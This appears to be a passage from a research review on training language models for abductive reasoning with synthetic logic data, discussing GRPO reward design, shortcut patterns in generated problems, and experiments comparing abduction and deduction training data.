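Flaws in the scoring method matter more in reinforcement learning than in a benchmark, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. The natural reward for synthetic abduction is a solver's verdict, and the main objection to it is that worthless premises can pass. Suppose a model trained with GRPO gives the same four answers about the lamp as before: C (the bulb works), D (someone has fitted a new bulb), Q (the light is on) and ¬A (the switch is off). In simplified form, GRPO makes each answer more or less likely according to the difference between its reward and the group's average.

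| Answer | Entailment check only | Exact match with D | Full solver check |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| D | 0 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Q | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| ¬A | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

If the reward is entailment alone, all four answers earn 1 and the model learns nothing from the problem. On harder problems, this reward favors repeating the observation, which always succeeds, over real attempts at an explanation, most of which fail. Rewarding only exact matches blocks the worthless answers but discourages C as strongly as a contradiction. The full check, with Q excluded from the abducibles, encourages only C and D.

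The full check does not rank good answers, which may be why GPT-5.4 and o3, both trained with checkable rewards, often gave valid but inexact answers on InAbHyD. A generator can add a preference to the reward, for example by giving a lower reward for an answer with a redundant part. Salimi and colleagues recommend rewards tied to qualities such as simplicity, because a model can become more accurate without looking for explanations. The training on consistency and diversity by He and colleagues was a step in that direction.

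The coverage and direction rewards in *CEDAR-GRPO* are another attempt to reward more than the final answer, but they too have weaknesses. A wrong answer with full coverage and the right direction earns 0.67, more than the 0.33 for a correct answer with no coverage and the wrong direction. The direction score also fits awkwardly with the formal definition. To test whether C explains the light, one assumes C and derives Q, reasoning from explanation to evidence. A trace that did only this would score 0 for direction, even though a solver performs the same check. A model has to search backwards for an explanation and then verify it forwards, so a reward for abduction should not penalize verification.

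Salimi and colleagues chose coverage and direction partly because a model can't easily raise either measure by writing more or by hedging. Both seem to help. For Qwen3-4B, the average gain was 5.9 points with correctness alone, 6.4 with coverage added, 6.3 with direction added, and 8.2 with both added.

Salimi and colleagues also measured how one model reasoned. After training, it considered more explanations, rejected more rival ones and corrected itself more often. The reward did not include these measures, but a language model judged both, and Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that using the same kind of judge for training and testing may be circular.

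### Shortcuts in generated data

A program that generates logic problems leaves patterns in them, and a model may learn those patterns instead of the logic. For instance, the number of rules in a problem partly predicts whether a statement is provable, and a model can use this without proving anything. In the classic demonstration, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on simple logic problems until it was nearly perfect on new problems from the same generator. It then failed on problems of the same type that were sampled by a different procedure.

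The clues that Young and colleagues' models exploited in AbductionRules have the same character.

Later work partly answers the objection. For this reason, Morishita and colleagues did not test on any of the synthetic corpora they trained on. The larger model gained almost 8 points on FOLIO, and this gain cannot come from patterns in the FLD×2 generator because experts wrote FOLIO's problems. Most of the gain on AbductionRules cannot come from those patterns either, because AbductionRules has its own generator and the Llama models saw only three examples from it in the prompt.

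The answer is less complete for *CEDAR-GRPO* because its training set includes AbductionRules. Salimi and colleagues sampled equally from items about animals and people, with and without rival rules, which makes it harder for the models to rely on a single cue. The modest gains on NeuLR, which comes from a different source, are probably better evidence of what the models learned about missing facts.

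Model size may not be the decisive factor. The models of Hua and colleagues were much larger than BERT, but those trained on abstract problems still did poorly when the same logic appeared in paragraphs. A high score on a generator's own held-out problems is therefore still weak evidence that the skill transfers. A new abduction corpus needs a test set from a different generator and, ideally, another written by people.

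### Abduction data against the same amount of deduction data

If training on deduction already improves abduction, a separate abduction corpus is worth building only if it improves abduction more. Testing this requires comparing the two with the same model, number of problems and training method. Morishita and colleagues compare deduction corpora with each other, while Hua and colleagues mix deductive and abductive problems in every training set. The published gains in *Beyond 'Aha!'* come from merging the abilities.

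*CEDAR-GRPO* comes closest. As a control, Salimi and colleagues trained two of their models on a similar-sized mixture of deductive and general reasoning problems, with the same answer format and amount of reinforcement learning, and rewarded only correctness. The table compares this control with their other versions. "All tasks" is the average change over the 11 tests, in points.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: all tasks | Qwen3-4B: ART | Qwen3-4B: NeuLR | DeepSeek 7B: all tasks | DeepSeek 7B: ART | DeepSeek 7B: NeuLR |
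|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.3% | 35.0% | – | 70.3% | 31.5% |
| Imitating written solutions to abduction problems | −0.4 | 66.8% | 33.3% | −0.4 | 72.0% | 33.3% |
| Deduction and general reasoning, rewarded for correctness | −0.8 | 64.5% | 37.8% | −1.7 | 69.3% | 34.3% |
| Abduction, rewarded for correctness | +5.9 | 71.8% | 38.8% | +3.8 | 73.5% | 33.0% |
| Abduction, all three rewards | +8.2 | 72.3% | 40.5% | +7.3 | 78.5% | 35.5% |
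| Only generation tasks, all three rewards | +5.4 | 67.5% | 40.3% | +2.8 | 69.5% | 41.3% |
| Only selection tasks, all three rewards | +4.5 | 68.3% | 35.0% | +3.1 | 72.8% | 33.3% |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth rows, which differ only in the training data. Overall, the model trained on abduction did clearly better, while the control did slightly worse than the untrained model. Salimi and colleagues conclude that the gains come specifically from abductive data.

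The results on individual tasks complicate that conclusion. On ART, abduction data beat the control by 7.3 and 4.3 points, but the abduction mixture includes everyday questions in almost exactly ART's format, where the model picks the likelier of two causes and answers "1" or "2". On NeuLR, the control was 1 point behind for Qwen3-4B and 1.3 points ahead for the DeepSeek model, so the two kinds of data were about equally useful for finding missing facts. This agrees with the large gain on AbductionRules from training on FLD×2, although the control contained more than formal deduction.

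The last two rows show the results of training on only one kind of abduction task. For the DeepSeek model, the generation tasks alone raised the NeuLR score by almost 10 points, more than the full mixture did. The selection tasks alone raised it by less than 2 points, and for Qwen3-4B they did not raise it at all. Training a model to choose explanations apparently does little to help it produce them. The generation tasks did little for ART scores, and the DeepSeek model's score fell slightly.

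The poor result from imitation training should also be read with caution. When Salimi and colleagues trained models to copy written solutions to the same abduction problems, the average score fell. Morishita and colleagues got large gains from imitation, but they used 100,000 problems with complete, correct proofs, whereas Salimi and colleagues used 1,920 problems with solutions that a program had to partly make up. The two studies differ too much in training method and amount of data for either to show which method suits abduction.

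Deduction and abduction tasks built from the same proofs would make a fair test of search, and they could also supply the missing comparison in training. One copy of a model would train on the deduction tasks and another on an equal number of abduction tasks. Both would then be tested on ART and on finding missing facts across gaps of one to five steps. If the narrower explanation of the AbductionRules result is right, the copy trained on deduction should keep up when the gap is one step and fall behind as it grows, because only the other copy has practised searching for a missing premise.
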